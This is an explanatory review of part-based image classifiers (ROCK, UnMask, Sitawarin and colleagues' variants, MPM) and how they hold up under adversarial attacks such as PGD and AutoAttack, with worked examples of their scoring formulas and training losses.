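# Part-based interpretable image classifiers and their adversarial robustness

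## Part-based recognition and adversarial attacks: the basics

A part-based image classifier, or part model, uses labelled parts of an object, such as the head, torso and legs, to identify the object in a picture. Some part models find the parts in each image and use them to make their decision, while others learn from part labels during training but don't look for parts afterwards.

An ordinary neural network turns the pixels of a bird photograph directly into a class name. A step-by-step part model first labels every pixel as head, torso, leg, some other part or background, then uses this part map to decide that the object is a bird. If someone shifts the brightness of each pixel by less than one per cent of its range, a person still sees the same bird. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, built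 an attack that searches for shifts of this kind that turn a bird's part map into that of, say, a cat. On a set of ten object classes that includes birds, the attack made their part model misclassify most of the pictures. Ordinary networks trained on the same pictures did even worse under a comparable attack.

### Adversarial examples and the attack budget

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use the term "adversarial examples" for inputs with small, intentionally worst-case changes that lead a model to a confident wrong answer. In their demonstration, an imperceptible pattern changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, from "panda" to "gibbon" (labels as given in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

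*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives a formal definition of an adversarial example. If a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c, then a second image z is an adversarial example for x when the classifier assigns z to any other class, z is a valid image, and the distance between x and z is at most ε (epsilon), the attack budget. The usual measure of distance is the ℓ∞ norm ("ell-infinity"), the largest change to any single value in the image.

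A colour pixel normally consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each number by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, could become anything from 112 to 128. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, so the attacker may alter all 150,528 values in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size.

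That freedom makes tiny changes effective. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. With ε = 8/255 and n = 150,528, the sum rises by about 4,700 times the average weight size, as much as switching about 4,700 values from fully dark to fully bright. Random noise of the same size does little harm because its contributions mostly cancel out.

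Budgets differ between experiments, so an accuracy figure means little without its budget. Researchers commonly use 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some part-model experiments use budgets as low as 0.5/255.

### How attackers search: PGD and AutoAttack

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute, for every pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the model's error. This list of directions is the gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, applies it repeatedly:

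x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

Here L is the loss, which measures the model's error on the true class y. The model's parameters are θ, and α is the step size. Π moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a red value of 120 that keeps increasing reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, so Π returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back down.

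PGD can show that an adversarial example exists but cannot rule one out. When it fails, there may be none within the budget, or the search may have been poor, so a model's accuracy under a PGD attack is an upper limit on its true robustness. Croce and Hein attribute many poor searches to the fixed step size and to the usual loss function, whose gradient shrinks towards zero when the model is very confident. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by 1,000, for example, changes none of its decisions but might leave PGD with no direction to follow. This effect, called gradient masking, has made weak defences look strong.

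Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts towards adversarial accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower adversarial accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

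AutoAttack is intended as a minimal test of robustness, and part models show why it is not a complete one. Three of its four attacks follow gradients, but a hand-written rule such as "the head must touch the torso" has no gradient. A fair test of a model with such rules needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

### Adversarial training and its price

The most dependable defence so far is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

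minimise over θ the average of [ maximise over δ the loss L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ within the budget that increases the loss most, and in the outer problem the trainer adjusts θ to keep the loss low even under that change. If the inner maximum were close to zero for every image, no permitted attack could succeed. In practice, nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with a few steps of PGD, update the parameters on the resulting images and repeat. This takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

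Gaining robustness this way lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into two parts, the images that the model gets wrong without an attack and the images that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary with another class. The paper also constructs an example in which the two goals conflict. A line is divided into short stretches of length ε with alternating labels. A classifier that learns the pattern perfectly makes no mistakes on unaltered points but is always wrong under attack, because an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stretch. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, whether or not it is attacked.

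Their training method, TRADES, uses an adjustable weight, β, to set the compromise between accuracy and robustness. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ where later papers write β.) It minimises the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus β times a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the unaltered and the attacked image. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased adversarial accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but reduced clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, from 91.3% to 81.7%.

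For this reason, neither number means much alone. In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary ResNet-50 in two ways on PartImageNet, a set of ImageNet photographs with hand-drawn part outlines. Standard adversarial training gave 74.7% clean and 37.7% adversarial accuracy, while TRADES at a gentle setting gave 90.6% and 7.7%. A new model could beat the first network on clean accuracy and the second on adversarial accuracy without improving on either overall. To compare models fairly, researchers can hold one number roughly equal and compare the other, or plot the whole curve as β varies.

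The best current robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares ordinarily trained classifiers with 186 robust ones from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean and 75.3% adversarial accuracy at 8/255, while the best ordinary model had 99.5% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points lower than that of ordinarily trained models with the same architectures. One of the strongest robust ImageNet models is Swin-L, a large network with no part labels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% clean accuracy for it and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255, on a sample of 1,000 images. The part models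 of 2022 and 2023 were compared with much smaller networks, so a win over a ResNet-50 from those years doesn't show how part models would do against today's best robust classifiers.

### Part maps and readable decisions

Segmentation assigns each pixel of an image to a category. In a photo of a bird, object segmentation marks the whole bird, while part segmentation separates the head, torso and legs. A network that does part segmentation, called a segmenter, produces the part map. For each pixel, it computes a score for every possible part and for the background, then assigns the label with the highest score.

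In Sitawarin and colleagues' model, the network that names the object receives only the segmenter's output, not the photograph. This makes the model readable by design, because whatever influenced the decision had to pass through the part map, which a person can inspect. An explanation added afterwards is a separate calculation about an ordinary network that has already decided, such as a heat map of the pixels that seem to have mattered most. The heat map can be misleading even when the decision is right, and it has no effect on the decision.

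Readability by design also has limits. The map shows that the model mistook a region for a cat's head, but not why, because the segmenter is as opaque as any other deep network. The coloured map is also simplified. It shows one label per pixel, while the second stage usually works with the underlying scores, in which a pixel can be 60% head and 40% torso.

### From geons to part models

The idea that objects are recognised by their parts comes from psychology. Biederman (1987), in *Recognition-by-Components*, proposed that people divide the image of an object at its deep concavities into simple solids, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. He called these solids geons and thought that 36 or fewer would be enough. A mug is a cylinder with a curved handle at its side, and the same two shapes in another arrangement make a bucket. Koralus (2008), summarising the theory in *Biederman's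 Recognition-by-Components (RBC) Theory of Image Recognition*, notes that it predicts robust recognition as long as the components remain recognisable.

Before deep learning, many computer vision systems represented an object as a set of parts, each with a local template, in a flexible arrangement. A deformable part model matches each template to the image near the part's expected position. The total score rises with the quality of the matches and falls as the parts move away from their expected positions. Neural networks trained end to end, from pixels to class name, were far more accurate, and most researchers stopped using parts for general object recognition.

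In 2022, two groups independently revived part-based recognition as a possible defence. Li, Wang and colleagues argued that small perturbations rarely fool people, who seem to recognise objects by their components, whereas ordinary networks learn from class labels alone. Sitawarin and colleagues argued that larger models and datasets were bringing diminishing gains in robustness, and that part labels offered richer information about the same pictures.

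The argument from human vision is suggestive but incomplete. Biederman's prediction holds as long as the components stay recognisable, but in a part model a neural network has to recognise them, and an attacker can target that network like any other. Robustness and human-like perception also do not necessarily go together. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed with each other, and asked 60 people to choose between two labels for each. Seventeen other robust models, not used to make the images, agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A part model's resemblance to human vision therefore cannot replace testing it under attack, though none of this is evidence against parts as a defence.

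### Three views and four questions

One view is that a model should classify from the predicted parts alone, as in two-stage part models such as ROCK (Li, Wang and colleagues). An attacker then has to change the part map coherently, which should be harder than shifting a single class score.

A second view is that part labels help mainly as a training signal. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to shape the internal features of its model, MPM, which then runs as an ordinary classifier.

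On the third view, a readable intermediate layer does not by itself defend a classifier, whether it holds part maps or the learned example patches of a prototype network. An attacker who can change the pixels can also change that layer's output, so any robustness has to come from how the model was trained.

The three views differ on four questions. The first is whether the gains survive attacks tailored to part models, since a hand-written rule can block a standard attack without making the model any safer. The second is whether the gains come from the part labels, the two-stage architecture or the adversarial training that usually accompanies them. The third is what detail a classifier loses when it works from a part map, because two species of bird can have the same parts in the same places and differ only in plumage. The fourth is whether part models resist attack because they rely on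 shape, while ordinary networks rely on surface texture.

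## First view: classify from the predicted parts alone

An attacker can make an ordinary network label a bicycle as a bird just by raising the score for "bird" above the score for "bicycle". If the network decides from parts, the attacker must also make it mistake the wheels, saddle and handlebar for a beak, wings and a tail.

Freitas, Chen and colleagues made this argument in *UnMask* (2020), two years before the part models of 2022. Their system protects an ordinary classifier with a second network that detects named parts in the same picture. A table lists the parts each class should have, and the system compares the predicted class's list with the parts it detected. It uses the Jaccard similarity, the number of parts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Suppose the table gives a bicycle four parts and a bird four different ones, and the network detects three of the bicycle's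 parts and nothing else. The similarity is 3/4 for "bicycle" and 0 for "bird". If the classifier's answer was "bird", the system treats the picture as a probable attack and replaces the answer with the class whose list fits best.

That replacement is a crude classification from parts alone, using their names but not their size or position, so it struggles to separate classes that share most of their parts. Freitas and colleagues found that this overlap mattered more to UnMask's success than the number of classes. Their experiments did not test the main claim, because the simulated attackers knew everything about the classifier but did not know that the part check existed, so none of them tried to change the parts.

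A related approach narrows the possible answers step by step, using features that should stay the same under attack. In *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness*, Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues (2019) sorted traffic signs by shape before naming them. In a small trial, they also used location to narrow the choice further, since a highway has no stop signs. Sitawarin and colleagues object that the structure of such a hierarchy depends heavily on the objects being classified, while parts such as heads, wheels and legs are more widely useful.

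Two-stage part models replace the ordinary classifier with one that takes only the predicted part map as input. Because the second stage has no other input, an attack can change the predicted class only by changing the map. The case for robustness also assumes that a part map is harder to change than a class score, which no design can guarantee.

There are two good reasons to expect it, though. First, part labels carry more information than a single class label. A network trained on class labels can use any pattern that goes with the class, including faint textures that mean nothing to a person. Part labels cover every pixel, so the network has to learn where the head ends and the torso begins. The gain in information is much smaller than the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture would suggest, because neighbouring pixels mostly have the same label. Second, an attacker needs a more elaborate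 result. One score that is too high is enough to produce a wrong class, but a part map that resembles another animal's needs several regions with suitable labels, sizes and positions.

The weak point is that one network computes all the pixel labels from shared internal features, so a perturbation that shifts those features can relabel thousands of pixels together. The attacker also only needs a part map that makes the second stage choose the wrong class, even if that map would not convince a person.

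Sitawarin and colleagues looked at ten randomly chosen test pictures and found that successful attacks gave most of the object's pixels part labels from the wrong class, but left the outlines of the parts and the border between object and background roughly correct. For example, a bird's head might be labeled as a four-legged animal's head in the same place. This suggests that the shapes are hard to move, as the argument predicts, but that an attack can succeed without moving them.

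### A segmenter and a small classifier

Sitawarin and colleagues write their model as a composition of two functions:

f = f_cls ∘ f_seg, that is, f(x) = f_cls( f_seg(x) )

The segmenter, f_seg, turns a colour image into K + 1 maps of the same height and width, one for each of K part labels and one for the background. Each map holds a score for every pixel. The classifier, f_cls, turns these maps into a probability for each class. One task is to distinguish people from vehicles in street scenes. The parts are head, torso, arms and legs for people, and windows, wheels, lights, licence plate and chassis for vehicles. With these nine parts and the background, the segmenter produces ten maps, or about 500,000 scores for a 224 by 224 pixel image, and the classifier reduces them to two probabilities.

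The segmenter is DeepLabv3+, a standard segmentation network, built around a ResNet-50. The classifier is so small that the whole model has only 26.7 million parameters, compared with 25.6 million for an ordinary ResNet-50, so it is hard to attribute a difference between the two models to their size.

The classifier was designed to decide only from the segmenter's output, to avoid depending on irrelevant features such as the background, and to use the position and size of the parts as well as their presence.

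This view bars the small classifier from using the original image because the classifier is probably easier to fool than the segmenter, and a direct path from the image would let an attacker bypass the segmenter. Sitawarin and colleagues also consider the counterargument that a classifier given both the image and the part map should do at least as well. It has strictly more information, and adversarial training could train it to ignore the image wherever the image is unreliable.

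They tested this by stacking the image with the part map as extra input to the classifier. The resulting model did slightly worse than the original, and they left the explanation to future work. The result supports withholding the image from the classifier, but it doesn't clearly support the reason for doing so, which is that an attacker could use the image to bypass the segmenter. Most of the loss was in clean accuracy, whereas such an attack should have mainly lowered adversarial accuracy.

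An ordinary network can learn to rely on the background, for example by associating grass with horses. A part model has a separate map for the background, so its designer can delete that map before the classifier receives the rest. Deleting it made little difference, apparently because the classifier had already learned to ignore the background.

The group also required every step to be differentiable, so that they could compute gradients, which measure how the output changes with small changes in the input. Adversarial training needs these gradients, and so do the standard attacks used to test the trained model.

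### Four variants of the model

The four variants, named Downsampled, Bounding-Box, Two-Headed and Pixel, have the same kind of segmenter but decide on the class in different ways.

Downsampled shrinks the part maps. It first applies a softmax at each pixel, which converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It then divides each map into a grid of 4 by 4 cells and averages the shares in each cell. A bird's head, for example, might be reduced to an average of 0.4 in one cell near the top and 0.1 in the cell beside it. A small network with one convolutional layer and two fully connected layers chooses the class from these averages.

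The softmax limits how much an attacker can gain by changing a single pixel. The 4 by 4 grid divides a map of 224 by 224 pixels into cells of 56 by 56, or 3,136, pixels. Without the softmax, an attacker could raise a cell's average by 1 by raising just one pixel's raw score by 3,136. With it, changing one pixel can move the average by at most 1/3,136, so the attacker has to relabel a large area to make a large difference, as the argument for part models requires. Other grid sizes gave similar accuracy.

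Bounding-Box instead summarises each part in five numbers: a score, two coordinates for its centre and two spreads that stand for its height and width. It calculates the score from the raw outputs of the segmenter. Let M_i(h, w) be the score of part i at row h and column w, and M_0(h, w) the background score there. Each pixel first gets a weight according to how likely it is to belong to the object:

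F(h, w) = sigmoid( Σ_k M_k(h, w) − M_0(h, w) )

The sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the part scores at a pixel add up to 4 more than the background score, the weight is 0.98. If they add up to 7 less, it is 0.001, and the pixel hardly counts. The score of part i is the weighted average over the whole image:

s_i = Σ M_i(h, w) · F(h, w) / Σ F(h, w)

For the centre and spread, the model uses the softmax shares, written m_i(h, w), and leaves out the background map. It works out what fraction of the part's total mass lies in each row, then takes the mean and standard deviation:

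p_i(h) = Σ_w m_i(h, w) / Σ_h Σ_w m_i(h, w)

c_i = Σ_h p_i(h) · h

σ_i = √( Σ_h p_i(h) · (h − c_i)² )

Suppose half of a head's mass lies in row 2 and half in row 3. The centre is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. Each row is 0.5 away from the centre, so the spread is √(0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.5. The same calculation over columns gives the horizontal centre and the width. This example uses plain row numbers, but the model rescales the coordinates so that they do not depend on image size. A small fully connected network then chooses the class from these numbers alone. With nine parts, it receives 45 numbers instead of half a million.

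Means and standard deviations change smoothly with the scores. An ordinary bounding box would be a poor substitute because its edges lie at the outermost pixels with a given label, so they jump when one distant pixel changes its label and stay fixed when the scores change without changing any label. But means and standard deviations are still sensitive to stray patches. If an attacker moves a tenth of the head's mass from rows 2 and 3 to row 12, the centre shifts only from 2.5 to about 3.5, but the spread rises from 0.5 to 2.9, so the head appears almost six times as tall to the classifier.

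Two-Headed gives the classifier DeepLabv3+'s internal features instead of the part map. DeepLabv3+ compresses the image into these dense features, then one branch uses them to produce the map and a separate branch uses them to choose the class. The classifier gets at least as much information as in Downsampled or Bounding-Box, but in a form that a person cannot easily interpret. This variant breaks the rule that the class should depend only on the predicted parts, and an attacker could in principle change the class while leaving the map intact.

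Pixel is the simplest variant and has no second network at all. At each pixel, it adds up the scores of all parts that belong to the same class, then averages the sums over the image. Take an image of two pixels and two classes, each with a head and a torso:

| | Bird head | Bird torso | Dog head | Dog torso | Bird total | Dog total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
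| Pixel 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | | | | | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The answer is "bird". Swapping the two pixels would not change it, because averaging ignores position. A bird with its head below its feet would get the same score as a normal one. If an attacker raised the dog-head score at pixel 2 from 3 to 4.5, the dog average would rise to 3.75 and the answer would change, even though the strongest label at each pixel would stay the same.

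Pixel classifies from the predicted parts alone but ignores their arrangement, so an attacker does not need to produce a plausible one. Sitawarin and colleagues found it slightly less accurate than the other variants, mostly on clean images, and attribute this to the missing spatial information. The small difference under attack suggests that arrangement is not an attacker's main obstacle. If it were, Pixel should have been clearly easier to attack.

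### Training on parts and classes together

In training, the model has to get both the class and the part map right. The loss is a weighted sum of the two errors:

L(x, y) = (1 − c_seg) · L_cls(x, y) + c_seg · L_seg(x, y)

L_cls is the usual classification loss, and L_seg is the average labelling error over all pixels. The weight c_seg lies between 0 and 1. Training uses only the class label when the weight is 0 and only the part labels when it is 1. With a class loss of 0.2, a segmentation loss of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5, the total is 0.4. Raising the weight to 0.9 brings the total to 0.56 and shifts the emphasis of training to the segmentation map. Sitawarin and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and found no clear best setting.

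The two stages form one differentiable function, so the class error also trains the segmenter. The segmenter learns to draw maps that show the parts correctly and let the small classifier pick the right class. These aims usually agree, but they can conflict. If the part labels have little weight in training, the segmenter could improve the class decision by encoding hints in the map that do not correspond to any part. The segmentation loss keeps the map accurate enough for a person to use.

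For adversarial training, the group first looks for the permitted change that does most damage to the class decision, then computes both losses on the attacked image:

x* = the image z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε that maximises L_cls(z, y)

L_adv(x, y) = (1 − c_seg) · L_cls(x*, y) + c_seg · L_seg(x*, y)

If the attack turns a bird's map into that of a four-legged animal, the class loss penalises the wrong answer and the segmentation loss penalises every pixel with a wrong part label. This trains the model to find the bird's real head and torso in an image designed to hide them. The argument that the map is hard to corrupt depends on this training. When the researchers trained the same model only on unaltered images, an attack on the segmenter destroyed most of the map.

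The TRADES version divides the work differently:

L_TRADES(x, y) = (1 − c_seg) · L_cls(x, y) + c_seg · L_seg(x*, y) + β · D( f(x), f(x*) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Here x* is the permitted image that makes this difference largest. The model learns the class from the unaltered image and the parts from the attacked one. The last term is the usual TRADES penalty, weighted by β.

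### ROCK and its rules about touching parts

In ROCK, Li and colleagues replaced the learned second stage with hand-written rules meant to state undisputed common knowledge, such as that a bird's torso connects to its head and legs. The segmenter learns only from part labels. It needs no separate class labels because each class has its own set of parts. "Bird head" and "cat head" are different labels, so a correct part label also identifies the class.

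ROCK evaluates how well the image fits each class in turn. For each pixel, the segmenter divides a total share of 1 among the background and all parts of all classes. For the class "bird", ROCK adds up the shares of the bird parts at each pixel. If their total is no larger than the background's share, ROCK labels the pixel as background. Otherwise, it labels the pixel as the bird part with the largest share.

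For example, a pixel might be 30% background, 25% bird head, 10% bird torso and 35% cat head. The bird parts add up to 35%, which is more than the background, so the pixel counts as head on the bird map. The cat's total is also 35%, so the pixel counts as head on the cat map. At this stage, the same pixel can count for more than one class. An attack that makes "cat head" the most likely label does not remove the head from the bird map, as long as the bird's combined share stays above the background's.

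For each part, ROCK then keeps only the largest connected region in the map and discards the others as probable errors. If the segmenter labels a region of 60 cells as head and a separate patch of 4 cells near a foot as head too, ROCK discards the patch. This gives ROCK an advantage over Bounding-Box, where a distant patch distorts the part's spread even if the rest of the part is correct.

The remaining regions are what the rules apply to. Two parts are linked if their regions together form one connected area. The rules for a bird in PartImageNet are:

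- head and body are linked
- wing and body are linked
- tail and body are linked
- foot and body are linked

Fish have a rule for the fin in place of the wing and foot. Two-legged animals have one for the hand.

Each link that ROCK finds has a confidence, P. This is the sum, over every cell in the two regions, of the share of the strongest part of the class in question. A link between large and clearly recognised parts therefore has a high confidence. Links also differ in importance. A wing can be hard to notice and a cat's legs are often hidden, so their absence says little. Li and colleagues weight each link by N, the number of times it occurs in the training images. The score for class c is:

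S_c = Σ_r N_r · match_r · P_r / Σ_r N_r

Here r runs over the rules for the class, and match_r is 1 if the two parts are linked and 0 otherwise. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

Suppose a class has two rules. The head–torso link occurs 80 times in training and has a confidence of 300 in the current image. The torso–leg link occurs 20 times and has a confidence of 100. The score is (80 × 300 + 20 × 100) / 100 = 260. An attack that separates the leg from the torso lowers the score only to 240, while one that separates the head from the torso lowers it to 20.

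The loss in the second case is abrupt. ROCK's maps are 28 by 28 cells, and a neck might be five cells wide. Relabelling those five cells as background could break the link and remove 240 points, even if the segmenter still recognised the rest of the head and torso perfectly. The same gap would hardly change the centres and spreads in Bounding-Box, which is instead sensitive to stray patches that have little effect on ROCK. An attacker cannot choose which cells to relabel this freely, because each pixel affects many cells and the on-off rule has no gradient to follow.

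Li and colleagues show several attacked pictures in which the part map is badly distorted but some links survive, and ROCK still gives the right answer. These examples illustrate how the rules can help, but not how often they do, because the group chose them from the cases in which ROCK succeeded.

The rules also help less when two classes have the same structure. The group's version of PartImageNet has 125 classes but only eight sets of rules, because all birds share one set, all fish share another, and so on. Suppose two bird species both match the head–body rule over the same 500 cells, with average shares of 45% and 35%. Their confidences are 225 and 175. If an attacker shifts six percentage points from the first species to the second in every cell, the confidences become 195 and 205, and the answer changes even though no part has moved and every link is intact. Between similar species,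 ROCK is therefore vulnerable to the same kind of small shift in scores as ordinary classifiers. The argument for parts is strongest when the attacker has to change the answer to a class with a different structure, such as from a bird to a fish or a bicycle.

Because ROCK keeps its rules separate from the learned segmenter, a person can change a rule without retraining the segmenter. But the segmenter also never learns to produce maps that suit the rules, which Li and colleagues suggest may explain a slight loss of accuracy on unaltered images. The rules can also come from data. In one experiment, the group used automatically discovered, unnamed parts and made a rule for every pair of parts that touched in at least 90% of a class's training images.

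When there are many classes, ROCK saves computation by applying its rules only to the ten that cover the largest area. It therefore cannot predict a class outside those ten, however well the class's parts fit together.

### What a person can inspect

All five designs can display a part map, but the map does not have the same role in each.

| Design | What the class decision uses | What a person can check |
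|---|---|---|
| Downsampled | The average share of each part in 16 cells | Roughly where each part lies and how much space it fills |
| Bounding-Box | Five numbers for each part | The strength, centre, height and width of each part |
| Two-Headed | Internal features shared with the segmenter | A part map that did not determine the class |
| Pixel | Part scores added by class and averaged | How strongly each pixel supports each class |
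| ROCK | Links between parts, weighted by frequency | Which links matched and how much each one added |

Once the map is complete, ROCK's decision is the easiest to follow. In the toy example, the score of 260 is 240 for the link between head and torso plus 20 for the link between torso and leg. A person can verify both by hand. If the answer is wrong, the same breakdown for the winning class shows which links that class matched.

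With Bounding-Box, a person can read the inputs but cannot see how the small network combines them. The best way to find out is to change an input, for example by moving the head's centre to the bottom of the picture, and see whether the class changes. This takes almost no computation because the segmenter does not have to run again. Downsampled allows similar experiments with its grid, although a change of 0.1 in one cell is harder to picture than a head twice as wide. Pixel simply adds the contributions together, as ROCK does, but they describe the strength of the evidence at each point, not the structure of the object.

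Two-Headed is different because its map is a second output. If the map shows a bird and the answer is "dog", the map does not explain the answer. The disagreement could still serve as a warning, much like a mismatch in UnMask.

Sitawarin and colleagues checked whether the predicted class follows the part map in the Downsampled and Bounding-Box models. In most of the images that the models misclassified, the part map was wrong too, especially after an attack. This makes sense because the classifier has no other input, and it means that a person could catch many of the errors by comparing the map with the photograph. The map alone would not be enough, because an attacked map can show a head, body and feet in sensible positions but all labeled as parts of the wrong animal.

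### Objects that have no parts

ROCK needs at least two parts to form a link. A basketball has only one obvious region, so there is no rule to match. The numerator and denominator of the formula would both be zero, and the class would have no score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest treating meaningful patterns, such as the curved lines on the ball, as parts.

PartImageNet++ has a simpler solution for objects that are hard to divide. Li and colleagues label a flatworm as a single part that covers the whole animal. This would work for all of Sitawarin and colleagues' variants, since a single part still has a size and a position. It would not help ROCK, because there is no second region to link to the first. Using a single part also removes much of the reason for using parts, since an attacker then needs to change only one label.

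Even when objects have obvious parts, someone has to choose which parts to label for each class, and that choice affects what the model can recognise. Li and colleagues left cars out of their version of PartImageNet because the dataset divides a car into body, tyre and side mirror, and the mirror is often too small to segment. Their other dataset, based on PASCAL-Part, divides cars into front, side and back, which they thought might be more appropriate.

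The number of labels grows quickly as a result. PartImageNet++ has about 3,300 part labels for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In a two-stage model, the segmenter must produce a map for each label every time it classifies a picture. Li and colleagues object that this adds parameters and computation that an ordinary classifier does not need.

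## Second view: use part labels in training and drop them afterwards

On the second view, part labels are useful because they improve the network's internal features during training. The network can learn to recognise heads, wheels and handles, then classify images directly, without basing its decisions on a part map. Li and colleagues built MPM (Multi-scale Part-supervised recognition Model) on this idea in 2024 and extended their study in January 2026.

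Proponents of this view, like the designers of two-stage part models, expect part labels to discourage shortcuts such as relying on texture, but they object to making every decision pass through a part map.

### The cost of a compulsory part map

The objection that part maps add parameters is stronger when there are more parts. In the street-scene task, Sitawarin and colleagues' Downsampled variant would pass 160 averages to its small classifier, 16 for each of ten maps (nine parts and the background). With the 3,308 part labels of PartImageNet++ and the background, it would pass 52,944. The two-stage model that Li and colleagues trained on ImageNet for comparison had 60.9 million parameters, while MPM runs with 25.6 million. Sitawarin and colleagues' original model, with far fewer parts, was only about 4% larger than an ordinary ResNet-50, so the objection matters mainly for datasets with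 many classes.

The other objection is that small parts, such as a beak or an ear, can disappear. A ResNet-50 shrinks a 224 by 224 pixel picture to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. If this network serves as the segmenter without additions, the part labels have to shrink to the same grid. Two-stage models can avoid this with finer maps. ROCK's maps have 28 by 28 cells, and the segmenter in Sitawarin and colleagues' model enlarges its maps again. But a two-stage model needs those extra layers every time it classifies a picture, while MPM needs its extra layers only in training.

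### Why part labels might teach better features

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved that finer labels can make a simple two-layer network more robust. Their data consist of several clusters, each with its own feature and each belonging to one of two classes. If the network is trained only on class labels, its neurons learn to respond to the average of all the features in a class, whereas training on cluster labels leads each neuron to respond to a single feature.

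Suppose features 1 and 2 indicate an animal, and features 3 and 4 a vehicle. An image has feature 1 at strength 1 and none of the others. An attacker lowers features 1 and 2 by 0.25 each and raises features 3 and 4 by 0.25 each, so the strengths become 0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. A network that adds up the features of each class gets 0.5 for both classes, and a slightly larger change would make it answer "vehicle". In a network that treats the features separately, feature 1 is still three times as strong as any other. With 100 features split evenly between the classes, the attacker can produce the same tie by moving each feature by 0.01.

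Li, Pan and colleagues saw the same pattern in larger networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two, then trained one ResNet-18 on the two merged labels and another on the original ten. On the two-class task, the network trained on ten labels was more accurate under PGD attacks.

This result supports part labels only by analogy. A cluster label identifies the kind of image, as a breed name does for a dog, while a part map labels regions within one image. Finer labels do not guarantee robustness either. Li, Pan and colleagues constructed a network that classifies almost every cluster correctly but is about as fragile as the averaging network. In their setting, gradient descent happens to find the robust solution instead.

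Part supervision is also a form of multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks from the same images. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness* that this generally makes networks harder to attack. Their theory covers an attacker who has to disrupt every task at once. The image changes that would harm different tasks partly cancel out, and for M independent tasks the network's vulnerability falls in proportion to 1/√M. Attacking MPM is easier because only the class has to change. For attacks on a single task, Mao and colleagues relied on experiments, in which learning a second task improved segmentation under attack by up to six points.

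*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim on 935 combinations of tasks and found no reliable gain under ℓ∞ attacks, the kind usually used to test part models. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task models built on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts. The choice of extra task mattered more than the number of tasks.

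Any benefit from part labels must therefore come from their use as an extra training task. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained MPM with outlines of whole objects instead of parts. Its adversarial accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 fell from 39.1% to 37.3%, slightly below the 38.1% of the same network trained without any outlines. The object outlines helped against two other kinds of attack, but the part outlines helped more.

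### Labels for the remaining images

The hand-drawn labels in PartImageNet++ cover 100 images per class, about one in thirteen of ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. To label the rest, Li and colleagues trained Mask R-CNN, a standard network that finds individual objects in a picture and names and outlines each one. They treated every part as a separate object, so "cat head" and "cat body" were two of 3,308 object categories.

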